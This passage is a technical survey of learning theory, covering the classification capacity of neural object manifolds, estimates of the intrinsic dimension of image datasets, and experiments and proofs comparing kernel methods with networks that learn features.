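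Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, give a short argument for this number that extends to manifolds. Take random points $x_\mu$ of length about one, and reverse the sign of those with label $-1$, so that the classifier needs $\langle w,x_\mu\rangle\ge\kappa$ for every point. Here $w$ has length $\sqrt N$, and $\kappa$ is the margin, which is zero if points may lie arbitrarily close to the hyperplane. The best $w$ is a weighted sum of the points with weights $\lambda_\mu\ge0$. The other points together contribute a standard Gaussian amount $t$ to $\langle w,x_\mu\rangle$, and the point itself adds $\lambda_\mu$. If $t$ is already at least $\kappa$, then $\lambda_\mu=0$. Otherwise $\lambda_\mu=\kappa-t$. Since the points are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of $w$ is the sum of the $\lambda_\mu^2$, which gives the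 capacity $\alpha_0(\kappa)$ for points:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)}=\frac NP=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\max(\kappa-t,0)^2\big].$$

For $\kappa=0$ the average is one half, so the capacity is 2. The argument wrongly treats the weights as independent of the points, but Clark and Sompolinsky show that the resulting errors cancel.

### From points to manifolds

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended the theory to whole manifolds. Capacity cannot exceed 2, the value for single points, because each manifold contains at least one point. The lower bound comes from expanding each manifold until it fills a flat subspace with $A$ dimensions. The weight vector must then be perpendicular to all $A$ directions, or some points would fall on the wrong side. With $P$ manifolds, this leaves $N-PA$ dimensions in which the classifier must separate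 $P$ points. Setting $P=2(N-PA)$ gives a capacity $P/N$ of $1/(A+\tfrac12)$.

Between these limits, capacity depends on the manifolds' size and shape. The best weight vector is again a weighted sum, with one point from each manifold or from its convex hull (the manifold together with all weighted averages of its points). Chung and colleagues call this the manifold's anchor point. It is usually the point closest to the wrong side, so it changes when the other manifolds move or receive different labels. Measure lengths in units of the distance from the origin to the manifold's centre. Let $\tilde s$ be the displacement of the anchor point from the centre, and let $t$ now be a vector of independent standard Gaussians, which represents the influence of the other manifolds along this manifold's own directions. The manifold radius $R$ and the manifold dimension $D$ are

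$$R^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde s\|^2,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\langle t,\tilde s\rangle}{\|\tilde s\|}\right)^2\right].$$

For a ball that is not too large, the anchor point lies on the surface in the direction opposite to $t$, so $R$ is the ball's radius and $D$ is its number of dimensions. Directions in which a manifold is thin contribute little to $D$. For small ellipsoids with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long, $D$ is about 14 instead of 200.

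The manifold dimension $D$ differs from the intrinsic dimension $m$. A closed curve has $m=1$ even if it bends through $A=100$ directions. Chung and colleagues found that $D$ for such a curve is roughly $2\log A \approx 9$ when the curve is small and approaches 100 when it is large. A linear classifier cannot follow the curve, so it has to account for every direction the curve bends into.

If $D$ is at least about 5, capacity depends almost entirely on $R$ and $D$. The anchor point lies on average $R\sqrt D$ closer to the wrong side than the centre does, so the centre needs that much extra margin. Dividing by the typical length of an anchor point, $\sqrt{1+R^2}$, gives

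$$\alpha\approx\alpha_0\!\left(\frac{R\sqrt D}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}\right),\qquad\text{and for large manifolds}\qquad \alpha\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and each object is a ball with $D=20$ and $R=0.8$. The margin is $0.8\times4.47/1.28\approx2.79$, and the capacity is about 0.114 objects per neuron, or 465 objects. The simpler formula gives 0.128, or 525 objects. The table compares this with other sizes.

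| Each object is | Objects that 4,096 neurons can separate |
|---|---|
| A point | 8,192 |
| A ball with $R=0.2$, $D=20$ | 2,450 |
| A ball with $R=0.8$, $D=20$ | 465 |
| A whole 20-dimensional flat subspace | 200 |

Capacity starts to fall steeply once $R\sqrt D$ exceeds one, which for $D=20$ means a radius of about 0.22.

### Correlations between manifolds

The formula assumes that the manifolds have unrelated positions and orientations. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) solves the case of spheres whose centres have correlation $\psi$ and whose axes have correlation $\lambda$. Correlating the centres has the same effect as multiplying every centre's distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1-\psi}$, and correlating the axes has the same effect as multiplying every radius by $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. With $\psi=0.75$, the balls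 in the example would behave as if their radius were 1.6 instead of 0.8, and the 4,096 neurons could separate only about 270 of them. Correlated axes help because a weight vector perpendicular to one object's directions of variation is then nearly perpendicular to the others' as well.

### Measurements in trained image networks

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They recorded the responses of 4,096 randomly chosen neurons in each layer to images from 50 classes, and treated the responses to each class as one manifold. They repeated this for five sets of classes. In one version they used all of the roughly 1,000 images per class, and in another they used only the 10% that AlexNet assigned to the class with the most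 confidence.

For the confident images, the manifold dimension fell from more than 80 in AlexNet's early layers to about 20 in its last feature layer, and the radius fell from more than 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8 at the end. The starting values are close to those of unrelated points. For $M$ random points grouped arbitrarily into an object, the theory gives $R=\sqrt{\pi-1}\approx1.46$ and $D\approx0.73M$, and the formula for large manifolds gives a capacity of exactly $2/M$. So at the pixel layer, the photographs of a class were hardly easier to separate from other classes than a random collection of photographs would be. In the last layers, capacity was about ten times that of unstructured points.

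An untrained AlexNet improved capacity very little. When Cohen and colleagues kept the trained network but assigned the images to classes at random, capacity stayed at the level of unstructured points in every layer. The improvement therefore requires training and is specific to the real classes. Most of it occurs in the last layers of all three networks.

The fall in dimension matters more than the fall in radius. With the rounded values above, the formula gives a sixfold increase in capacity. Lowering only $D$, from 80 to 20, would increase capacity by a factor of 3.8, and lowering only $R$, from 1.4 to 0.8, would increase it by a factor of 1.7. In a similar calculation with the measured geometry of each layer, Cohen and colleagues kept the radius at its value in the pixel layer and obtained from 90% of the full capacity in early layers to 55% in the last ones.

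The researchers also built smooth manifolds by shifting or shearing single images by up to 16 pixels. For the largest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer. These manifolds have an intrinsic dimension of one or two at every layer, so the network made them easier to separate without lowering $m$.

Training also reduced the correlations between the classes' centres, which remained high with random weights. To allow for these correlations, Cohen and colleagues removed the directions that the centres share and then applied the theory for uncorrelated manifolds. They checked the resulting capacity estimates by projecting the responses onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until a hyperplane could separate only half of the random labellings. The two methods agreed well for AlexNet and VGG-16. However, Wakhloo and colleagues found that the correction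 substantially overestimates capacity in the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained without labels, while their own formula remained accurate.

### Separability and sample complexity

Capacity concerns whether a separating hyperplane exists when the manifolds are fully known, not how many examples a method needs to find it. Chung et al. and Cohen et al. both leave generalization to unseen views for later work. Cohen et al. expect generalization to improve as $R$ and $D$ fall, because the same geometry allows larger margins, but they do not test this.

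Measuring capacity from only a few views of each object can greatly overestimate it. With a single image per object, almost any representation has a capacity of 2, however badly it would handle a second image. Comparisons with shuffled classes of the same size are therefore more informative than the raw numbers. The ImageNet measurements also probably include many images from the networks' training data, because the standard validation set has far fewer than 1,000 images per class.

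Random labels also differ from the labels in real tasks. Suppose a representation places all animals close together and all vehicles close together. Separating animals from vehicles is then easy and may take few examples, but a classifier for random labels has to split each group, which is harder because the centres are correlated. A change that lowers capacity can therefore improve accuracy on the real task.

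In one simple model, though, capacity does determine accuracy. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, consider a two-layer network whose labels depend on one hidden direction. They train the first layer for a single gradient step and let $n$, $d$ and the number of neurons grow in proportion. They prove that a larger step gives a higher capacity and that, for fixed ratios, test accuracy increases with capacity, so at equal $n$ the network with the more separable representation predicts better. The proof does not cover further steps, because the Gaussian approximation it relies on may fail after the first.

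### Degrees and kinds of feature learning

Chou and colleagues mainly aim to use capacity to measure how much a network has learned about the task. Lazy training can raise accuracy while hardly changing the hidden layer, so accuracy alone does not show whether the network has learned features. Weight changes are not conclusive either, because weights can change without making the representation more useful.

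They trained two-layer networks on clouds of Gaussian points, and VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the output scale to move gradually from lazy training to feature learning. They measured the last layer's responses to test data. Test accuracy rose during training at both ends of the range, but capacity rose more the further the network was from the lazy regime. On the Gaussian clouds, capacity distinguished the scales better than changes in the weights or the alignment of the tangent kernel with the labels. In another experiment, they made some clouds harder to separate from the start by giving them more dimensions. Capacity ranked the initial representations correctly, whereas a standard measure of their alignment with the labels put them in the wrong order.

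Networks can reach the same capacity with different combinations of manifold radius and dimension. By the formula for large manifolds, halving $D$ from 20 to 10 would leave capacity unchanged if $R$ also grew from 0.8 to 1.9. Chou and colleagues observed a trade-off of this kind in their two-layer networks. Moving away from lazy training at first reduced both the radius and the dimension, but with still stronger feature learning the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, capacity improved more during training when the initial weights were low-rank than when they were high-rank. Both kinds ended with about the same capacity, because the high-rank networks had started with more, but the low-rank networks finished with larger radii and smaller dimensions.

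Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze their hidden layers, and fitted a linear classifier to the 100 new classes in CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes improved as training moved away from the lazy regime, then dropped sharply at the strongest feature learning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop, even when the images were corrupted. The manifolds of the new classes had grown in radius in VGG-11 and in dimension in ResNet-18. A network can apparently discard variation that its own classes don't need but others do, so a representation with high capacity for one set of classes may not have high capacity for another.

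### What random layers can separate

An untrained AlexNet did little to increase capacity, but a random layer can still make classes separable if it is wide enough. Liu and Yang (2026) prove in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that after two random ReLU layers, a hyperplane can separate two entire classes with high probability. Each class must be a union of finitely many convex pieces, with a gap between every piece of one class and every piece of the other. If the pieces are unbounded, the directions from one piece to the other must satisfy a further condition.

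It suffices for each layer to have a number of neurons proportional to the square of the Gaussian width of these directions. The Gaussian width is the average of the directions' largest inner product with a random Gaussian vector. (For a small object manifold, $R\sqrt D$ is approximately the same measure of size.) Its square is at most the number of dimensions that the directions span, so with everything else fixed, the required number of neurons per layer is at most linear in this intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the ambient dimension $d$. According to Liu and Yang, earlier guarantees for bounded classes allowed layer widths exponential in the intrinsic dimension.

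The linear bound holds the number of convex pieces fixed. The bound can grow exponentially with that number, and curved classes may need very many pieces. If the classes are two concentric spheres, a convex piece of the outer sphere has to avoid the inner one, so it can cover only a small cap, and the number of caps needed grows exponentially with the dimension. The linear bound therefore does not remove the curse of dimensionality for curved data.

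Liu and Yang placed four flat ellipsoids in an XOR pattern in 1,024 dimensions. They raised the intrinsic dimension from 32 to 512 while making the ellipsoids thinner to keep the Gaussian width almost constant. Layers of 16 and 24 neurons were enough in at least 95% of trials at every intrinsic dimension tested. When they instead fixed the intrinsic dimension at 128 and enlarged the ellipsoids, the required widths rose to 56 and 256. These results are consistent with the failure of random features on the XOR clouds of Refinetti and colleagues, because those clouds overlap, whereas the ellipsoids have a longest semi-axis of 0.1 and are at least 1 apart.

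Random layers can also fail where a tiny designed network succeeds. Let the inputs lie in the plane with $x_1\ge0$. The negative class is the strip with $|x_2|\le\tfrac12$, and the positive class consists of the strips on either side with $1\le|x_2|\le2$. Two neurons separate the classes:

$$\sigma(x_2)+\sigma(-x_2)-\tfrac34=|x_2|-\tfrac34.$$

A random neuron almost surely has a nonzero weight on $x_1$. Far enough along the strips, $x_1$ dominates, and the neuron is either on for all three strips or off for all three. The random network is then linear in that region, so the response to a point in the middle strip is the average of the responses to points in the two outer strips. No hyperplane can separate the middle response from both outer responses. Liu and Yang prove that this happens at every finite width and depth. A trained network could avoid the problem by reducing its weights on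 $x_1$, as in the stripe model. The example requires strips of infinite length.

The theorem gives a number of neurons, or features, that guarantees a separating hyperplane exists, but it doesn't give the number of training examples needed to find one. It also concerns one fixed pair of classes, whereas capacity is the number of objects per neuron for which a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling. With the rounded AlexNet values, separating 50 classes would take about 2,700 neurons at the pixel layer's capacity and 440 at the last layer's. A fixed representation can make up for poor geometry with more features, but a classifier then has more weights to learn.

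### Counting labellings of low-dimensional data

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) connects the geometry of the data more directly to the number of examples by extending Cover's count to points from a low-dimensional set, after any fixed feature map. The number of points at which most labellings stop being separable is twice the number of dimensions that the set spans. If the set has several components, the one that spans the fewest dimensions determines this threshold. Curvature affects the threshold, as it does manifold capacity. A curve that spans 300 dimensions has a threshold of 600 points, although its intrinsic dimension is one.

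They also study ambiguous generalization, which occurs when some hyperplanes that fit the training labels assign a new point $+1$ and others assign it $-1$. Suppose there are 100 labelled points, and every separable labelling is equally likely. If the points fill 784 dimensions, the label of a new point is always ambiguous. If they lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, Cover's count gives only about a 10% probability that the label is ambiguous.

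A fixed nonlinear feature map raises the number of dimensions that the data spans. If the features are all products of two coordinates, including squares, data in a 10-dimensional subspace spans 55 dimensions, and the threshold is 110 points. For inputs that fill 1,000 dimensions, the threshold is about a million points. The threshold does not depend on the target, so it stays the same even if only a few input directions affect the output.

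## Tests on real images

The latent coordinates and target for photographs are unknown, so tests on them are less direct than tests on artificial data. Researchers can still estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension and alter images in ways that, according to the theory, should harm kernel methods more than networks.

### Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use the distances from each input to its nearest neighbours. On an $m$-dimensional manifold, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is roughly proportional to $k^{1/m}$. From the 10th neighbour to the 20th, the distance doubles if $m=1$ but grows by only 5% if $m=14$ and 2% if $m=35$.

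Goldt and colleagues cite early estimates of this kind. They put $m$ at about 14 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and at about 35 for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, measured more datasets with a maximum-likelihood estimator. If $r_{ij}$ is the distance from the $i$-th input to its $j$-th neighbour, the estimate is

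$$\hat m=\frac{n(k-1)}{\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{j<k}\ln(r_{ik}/r_{ij})}.$$

The table shows their results for several values of $k$. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Ambient dimension | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ | Multiplied by $(k-1)/(k-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14–15 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 18–20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 | 26–28 |
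| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 | 45–52 |

The estimates increase with $k$, probably because of how they were calculated. In a test on artificial images, Pope and colleagues' estimates rose from 6.1 at $k=3$ to 11.8 at $k=20$, almost exactly in proportion to $(k-2)/(k-1)$. This would happen if they used $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ in the formula. Dividing by this factor, as in the last column, removes most of the dependence on $k$.

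### How reliable the estimates are

The artificial images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into an image. Pope and colleagues fixed most of the 128 numbers at zero and varied the rest, so $m$ can be no larger than the count of varied numbers. For 10,000 images of one dog breed and $k=5$, the estimates were 9.3 with 8 varied numbers, 23.5 with 32, 28.7 with 64 and 28.5 with 128. The generator may not make full use of all 128 numbers, but the levelling off suggests that the true dimension could be much larger than an estimate of about 30.

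When Pope and colleagues added noise in 256 dimensions to CIFAR-10, the estimate at $k=5$ rose only from 21 to 28, although the true dimension was then at least 256. The estimate is based on distances between neighbouring images, which mostly reflect the directions in which the images vary a lot. A low estimate therefore does not show that the data lies exactly on a low-dimensional manifold.

Other estimators give very different numbers. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained 11 from the ratio of the first two neighbour distances, 7 from distances along a graph of neighbours, and 96 from a method that tries to correct for curvature and uneven density. They preferred maximum likelihood because it came closest to 10 on images generated from ten free numbers. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on photographs of a sculpted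 face with three known degrees of freedom, two for the camera and one for the light. Six methods gave between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two gave 10 and 26. For the digit 1 in MNIST, the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

Some of the errors have known causes. In high dimension, even the nearest neighbours are far away, so a ball containing them may reach past the edge of the data and hold fewer points than the formula assumes. The estimate is then too low. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) found that this shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension. They also proved that the layers of nearly all common networks cannot increase intrinsic dimension. Since the usual estimates do increase in early layers, even comparisons between layers can be misleading.

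Differences in contrast between photographs may lower the estimates further. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) multiplied 70-dimensional Gaussian vectors by random amplitudes. A standard method that combines distances and angles estimated the dimension at 22.8, and at 71.9 after they divided out the amplitudes. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, reducing the differences in amplitude also brought the estimates from two versions of the method closer together.

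Noise, by contrast, makes the estimates too high when the true dimension is low. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested the two-neighbour method on 500 noisy points from spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were 2 to 18 times too high, with an estimate of 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. *HomID* (2025) identifies anisotropic geometry as another source of error.

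In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) built a more controlled test from images of simple shapes and household objects, which they shifted, rotated and resized in small steps. Because they knew every degree of freedom, they could compute the curvature and volume of the image manifolds accurately. Their approach works only up to four or five dimensions, so it cannot show whether an estimate of 14 or 43 is right.

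### Intrinsic dimension and the number of examples

Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects sample complexity. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to distinguish generated images of two dog breeds. They generated the images from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. At a fixed image size, the network needed more examples to reach the same error when there were more free numbers. With 128 free numbers, changing the image width from 16 to 256 pixels hardly changed the learning curves.

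This result agrees with the theory of data on a manifold, but it does not distinguish networks from kernels. Pope and colleagues did not test kernels, and they changed the image size by copying or dropping pixels. If each pixel is replaced by four identical ones, every inner product between two images is multiplied by four, so a kernel that normalizes its inputs makes the same predictions as before.

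On real datasets the relationship was looser. For pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all at the same resolution, a higher estimated dimension mostly went with a higher sample complexity, but some learning curves crossed when there were few examples. These datasets also differ in many other ways. For a better-controlled comparison, Pope and colleagues applied up to four kinds of transformation, such as rotation and scaling, to images of letters in several fonts. The estimated dimension at $k=5$ rose from 3.2 to 9.4, and the number of examples needed generally rose with it.

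### Adding noise to high frequencies

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their proposal that kernels do well on photographs because the coarse patterns that determine the labels also account for most of the variance. If so, adding variance in the other directions should reduce the performance of kernels more than that of networks.

The tests used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, with 784 pixels each. For every training and test image, the researchers subtracted the average brightness and computed the strength of each spatial frequency with a discrete cosine transform. They added Gaussian noise to roughly the highest three quarters of the frequencies, converted the result back into an image and rescaled its vector of pixel values to a fixed length. The frequencies without added noise contained over 95% of the variation in the original dataset.

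The noise level $\tau$ is the length of the noise divided by the length of the image. At $\tau=3$, the original image accounts for about a tenth of the squared length of the noisy one, so each low-frequency direction has a tenth of its former share of the variance. The earlier argument about weights in the spiked covariates model implies that a kernel would then need about ten times as many examples to learn a linear function of those directions and a hundred times as many to learn a quadratic one. A network can instead reduce its weights on the noisy directions.

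Ghorbani and colleagues compared a two-layer ReLU network with 4,096 neurons, a tangent model of the same width, and a random-features model with 321,126 neurons. At these widths, each model has about 3.2 million adjustable parameters. The comparison also included kernel ridge regression with the kernels corresponding to the tangent and random-features models, and linear and quadratic polynomials.

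Without noise, all the models except the linear one had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the accuracy of random features, the tangent model and both kernels fell rapidly. The network's accuracy also fell, but it stayed well above theirs.

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the experiment on greyscale images of airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. The network's lead over its tangent kernel grew from 0.6 percentage points without noise to 4.5 at $\tau=3$. With a test set of this size, the 0.6-point lead could be due to chance, but the 4.5-point lead probably is not.

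The result matches the prediction, but noise changes the difficulty of the task as well as the distribution of variance. It hides any information about the label in the high frequencies, and the gap between two methods that both do well on an easy task can widen when the task gets harder. A useful control would have been equally strong noise that did not make the inputs more isotropic. Every model also had the same number of training examples throughout, so the experiment measures a loss of accuracy, not an increase in sample complexity.

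The experiment is also limited evidence about ordinary photographs. The added noise is irrelevant to the label by construction, so the network's lead shows that it handles irrelevant directions better when they are added artificially. The similar accuracies on the original images are consistent with the proposal that the informative directions dominate the variance, but also with a target that depends on so many directions that feature learning would help little.

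### Replacing low frequencies

In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues left the high frequencies unchanged and replaced the low ones with Gaussian noise. The noise had the same means and covariances as the low-frequency components of the training images, so those directions still had large variance but no longer contained information about the individual image. Any method then had to classify the images from directions of small variance. A kernel needs many examples to learn functions of such directions, whereas a network can increase its weights along them.

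The Fashion-MNIST experiments compared fully connected networks of two and three layers, with 4,096 neurons per hidden layer, to the corresponding tangent kernels. The CIFAR-10 experiments compared Myrtle-5, a small convolutional network with about 7 million parameters, to its tangent kernel. Kernels and networks had comparable accuracy on the original images. As the share of replaced frequencies grew, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks' on both datasets.

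This experiment complements the one with high-frequency noise because it hardly changes the variances, so the kernels' decline cannot be due to more isotropic inputs. The task again gets harder for every method, because the replacement destroys information. But difficulty alone is unlikely to have widened the gap in both experiments, since the two changes remove different parts of the image.

Convolution may also give networks an advantage on images, but it cannot by itself explain the widening gap on CIFAR-10, because Myrtle-5 and its kernel share a convolutional structure. However, the theory of effective dimension does not strictly predict this gap, because it covers only rotation-invariant kernels. A convolutional network may also have learned useful local filters, which need not correspond to a few directions in the space of whole images.

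### Learning curves on handwritten digits

Paccolat and colleagues trained a 16-layer convolutional network to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, using training sets of different sizes and averaging the results over five random starts. The test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.5}$ with feature learning and $n^{-0.3}$ with the tangent kernel computed at the start of training, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as much data with feature learning and about 10 times as much with the kernel.

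These exponents are close to those given by the scaling theory behind the stripe model. For a target with two informative directions, the theory gives exactly 0.5 for feature learning in any ambient dimension, and slightly more than one third for lazy training. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the theory describes a two-layer network without convolution, trained on Gaussian inputs.

Paccolat and colleagues also repeated the frozen-kernel test from the stripe model. The tangent kernel from the end of training again did far better than the initial kernel and about as well as the network, slightly outperforming the network at the largest sample size. Here too the procedure uses twice as many examples as training the network, and doubling the data would lower the network's error by 29%, according to the measured exponent. A kernel built only from the last hidden layer also predicted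 well, though generally not as well as the network.

The representation in the last hidden layer had also become simpler. In a plot of its two leading principal components, the digits lay close to a curve, much as the inputs do in a network trained on the stripe model. But the representation's dimension, estimated from distances between neighbouring points, was about 6, possibly because the curve has some thickness.

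Paccolat and colleagues see these similarities as evidence that networks learn MNIST mainly by compressing uninformative directions. But the kernel would change similarly whenever training makes it more sensitive to the differences between classes, whatever those differences are. The more direct test from the stripe model, compressing the data by hand, can't be done on MNIST because nobody knows which directions to shrink.

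Paccolat and colleagues note that feature learning tends to help convolutional networks on images, but does not consistently help fully connected networks trained by plain gradient descent. Linear invariance has more difficulty explaining the fully connected case, which is one reason Petrini doubts it. The advantage on photographs therefore seems to depend on the architecture too, or on structure that a single set of directions cannot describe.

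### Comparing hidden manifold data with images

Goldt and colleagues looked for similarities between training on hidden manifold data and training on images. They first trained two-layer networks of different widths on hidden manifold data and on classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. In both cases, the wider networks did better than a network with one hidden neuron only after a plateau, once their neurons began to specialize. The results were similar on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But such plateaus also occur with isotropic inputs, so they are weak evidence that the hidden manifold model is realistic.

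In a more specific test of easy and hard examples, Goldt and colleagues trained 100 two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start and for a single pass over the data. They counted how often the networks classified each training image correctly. The networks classified many images correctly almost every time or almost never, but this pattern disappeared when the labels were random.

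They repeated the test on three artificial datasets, with labels from a network twice as wide as the ones they trained:

| Inputs | Labels depend on | Consistently easy and hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | The inputs | No |
| Hidden manifold | The inputs | Yes |
| Hidden manifold | The latent coordinates | Yes |

The hidden manifold model therefore resembles CIFAR-10 more closely than isotropic data does in this respect. The resemblance comes from the inputs, since it appears whether or not the labels depend on the latent coordinates. It may come from the inputs' very unequal variances rather than from the curved manifold, because the comparison did not include Gaussian inputs with the same covariances. Goldt and colleagues trained only networks in these tests, so the results do not show whether the same examples would be easy or hard for a kernel method.

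## Network advantages that do not come from low-dimensional inputs

Photographs have many kinds of structure, so experiments on them cannot isolate the effect of low dimension. Two theoretical results from 2026 compare learned and fixed features in settings where low-dimensional inputs cannot explain the difference between them. In one, the inputs lie on a circle, so a kernel benefits from the low dimension as much as a network does. In the other, the inputs can have any distribution, including one that fills all $d$ dimensions.

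### Folding an interval

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, study inputs on the unit circle, which has intrinsic dimension 1. There are no uninformative directions for a network to discard. They build the target from the tent map,

$$\tau(z)=2\sigma(z)-4\sigma(z-\tfrac12),\qquad 0\le z\le1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. It rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at $z=1$. In effect, the map folds the interval in the middle and stretches it back to its original length, so $z$ and $1-z$ give the same value.

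The sawtooth applies the tent map $L$ times, so with $L=3$ the input 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. With $L=2$, the second map reaches its peak when the first gives 1/2, which happens at $z=1/4$ and $z=3/4$. With $L=3$ there are four peaks, at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Each further application doubles the number of peaks but needs only two more neurons, so a network of 12 layers and 24 neurons can produce 2,048 peaks. Ganguli and Constantinescu place the sawtooth on one half of the circle and its mirror image on the other.

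### What the sawtooth costs a kernel

On the circle, the features of the tangent kernel are sine and cosine waves, and a wave of frequency $k$ has a weight proportional to $1/k^2$. A deeper network's kernel changes this weight only by a constant factor. The sawtooth's main frequency is proportional to $2^L$, so its weight is proportional to $4^{-L}$. Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that kernel ridge regression needs at least on the order of $4^L$ examples.

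This figure is probably too high, though the number of examples needed is still exponential in $L$. The figure relies on a lower bound for the error that is proportional to the target's squared norm in the kernel's space, divided by $n$, but the standard error rate for this kernel is below that bound at the relevant sample sizes. To fit frequency $k$, kernel ridge regression also has to fit the roughly $2k$ waves of lower frequency, and noise in the outputs adds an error of order $1/n$ for each, so it needs about $k$ examples, or on the order of $2^L$ for the sawtooth. Far fewer would not be enough, because the kernel's prediction is nearly straight between neighbouring training points, so it cannot match a wave with more peaks than there are points.

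For comparison, Ganguli and Constantinescu bound the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over targets computed by ReLU networks of depth $L$, width $w$ and norm at most $R$. The norm adds up the sizes of the weights layer by layer. With $n$ examples, the squared error lies between $Lw^2R^2/n$ and $L^2w^2R^2/n$, up to constants and logarithms. The sawtooth has $w=2$ and $R=6L$, so the number of examples needed for a given error grows at a rate between $L^3$ and $L^4$.

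| Folds $L$ | Best method, lower ($L^3$) | Best method, upper ($L^4$) | Kernel, standard rate ($2^L$) | Kernel, published bound ($4^L$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 16 | 256 |
| 12 | 1,728 | 20,736 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 20 | 8,000 | 160,000 | 1.0 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 30 | 27,000 | 810,000 | 1.1 billion | $10^{18}$ |

These figures ignore constants. With the published bound, the kernel clearly falls behind by $L=12$. With the standard rate, its requirement exceeds $L^4$ only after $L=16$.

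This is consistent with the equal rates for kernels and networks on a smooth manifold, because those rates describe how the error falls with $n$ for targets of limited slope, while the sawtooth's slope is $2^L$.

### Training does not find the sawtooth

The upper bound of order $L^4$ holds for the network with the lowest training error in the class, not for a network trained by gradient descent. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried wider and deeper networks, residual connections, smooth activations and several optimizers, but no training run recovered the sawtooth for $L\ge5$. Every run levelled off at a test error of about 1/12, which is the variance of the sawtooth and so the error of always predicting its mean. The result therefore shows that the kernel is far from optimal on this target, but not that trained networks do better.

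On smooth targets, the kernel did at least as well with enough data. For low-frequency cosine waves and 5,000 examples, its error was about $10^{-11}$, compared with $10^{-7}$ for a wide two-layer network. The inputs lie on the same circle for both the smooth targets and the sawtooth, so the kernel's difficulty comes from the sawtooth's rapid oscillation.

Ganguli and Constantinescu found a large advantage for trained networks on a different problem, learning the product of four out of 30 coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. With 10,000 examples, a two-layer network had an error of about $3\times10^{-7}$, while the tangent kernel did no better than predicting a constant. But this target depends on only a few directions, as in an index model.

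### Fixed features under every input distribution

Barzilai (2026) writes in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that all earlier proofs of a computational advantage for learned features assume a specific input distribution. The results for index models, for example, mostly assume isotropic Gaussian inputs. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proves an exponential advantage over every fixed set of features, but only for a particular family of distributions. Barzilai also counts *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) among these proofs, although its learning guarantee for three-layer networks makes no assumption about the inputs.

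In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether this restriction is unavoidable. Specifically, they asked whether a linear model on fixed features can learn a class of targets whenever gradient descent on a neural network can learn that class under every input distribution.

To make the question precise, they use dimension complexity. Consider a class of targets with values $+1$ and $-1$. Its dimension complexity is the smallest number $p$ for which some feature map $\phi$ from inputs to $\mathbb{R}^p$ represents every target $h$ in the class as

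$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\langle w_h,\phi(x)\rangle\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

The weights $w_h$ may depend on the target, but the features may not. For example, if each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and the targets are all the products $x_ix_j$ of two different coordinates, those $d(d-1)/2$ products can serve as the features, so the dimension complexity is at most $d(d-1)/2$. The signs have to be right at every input, so the definition does not involve an input distribution.

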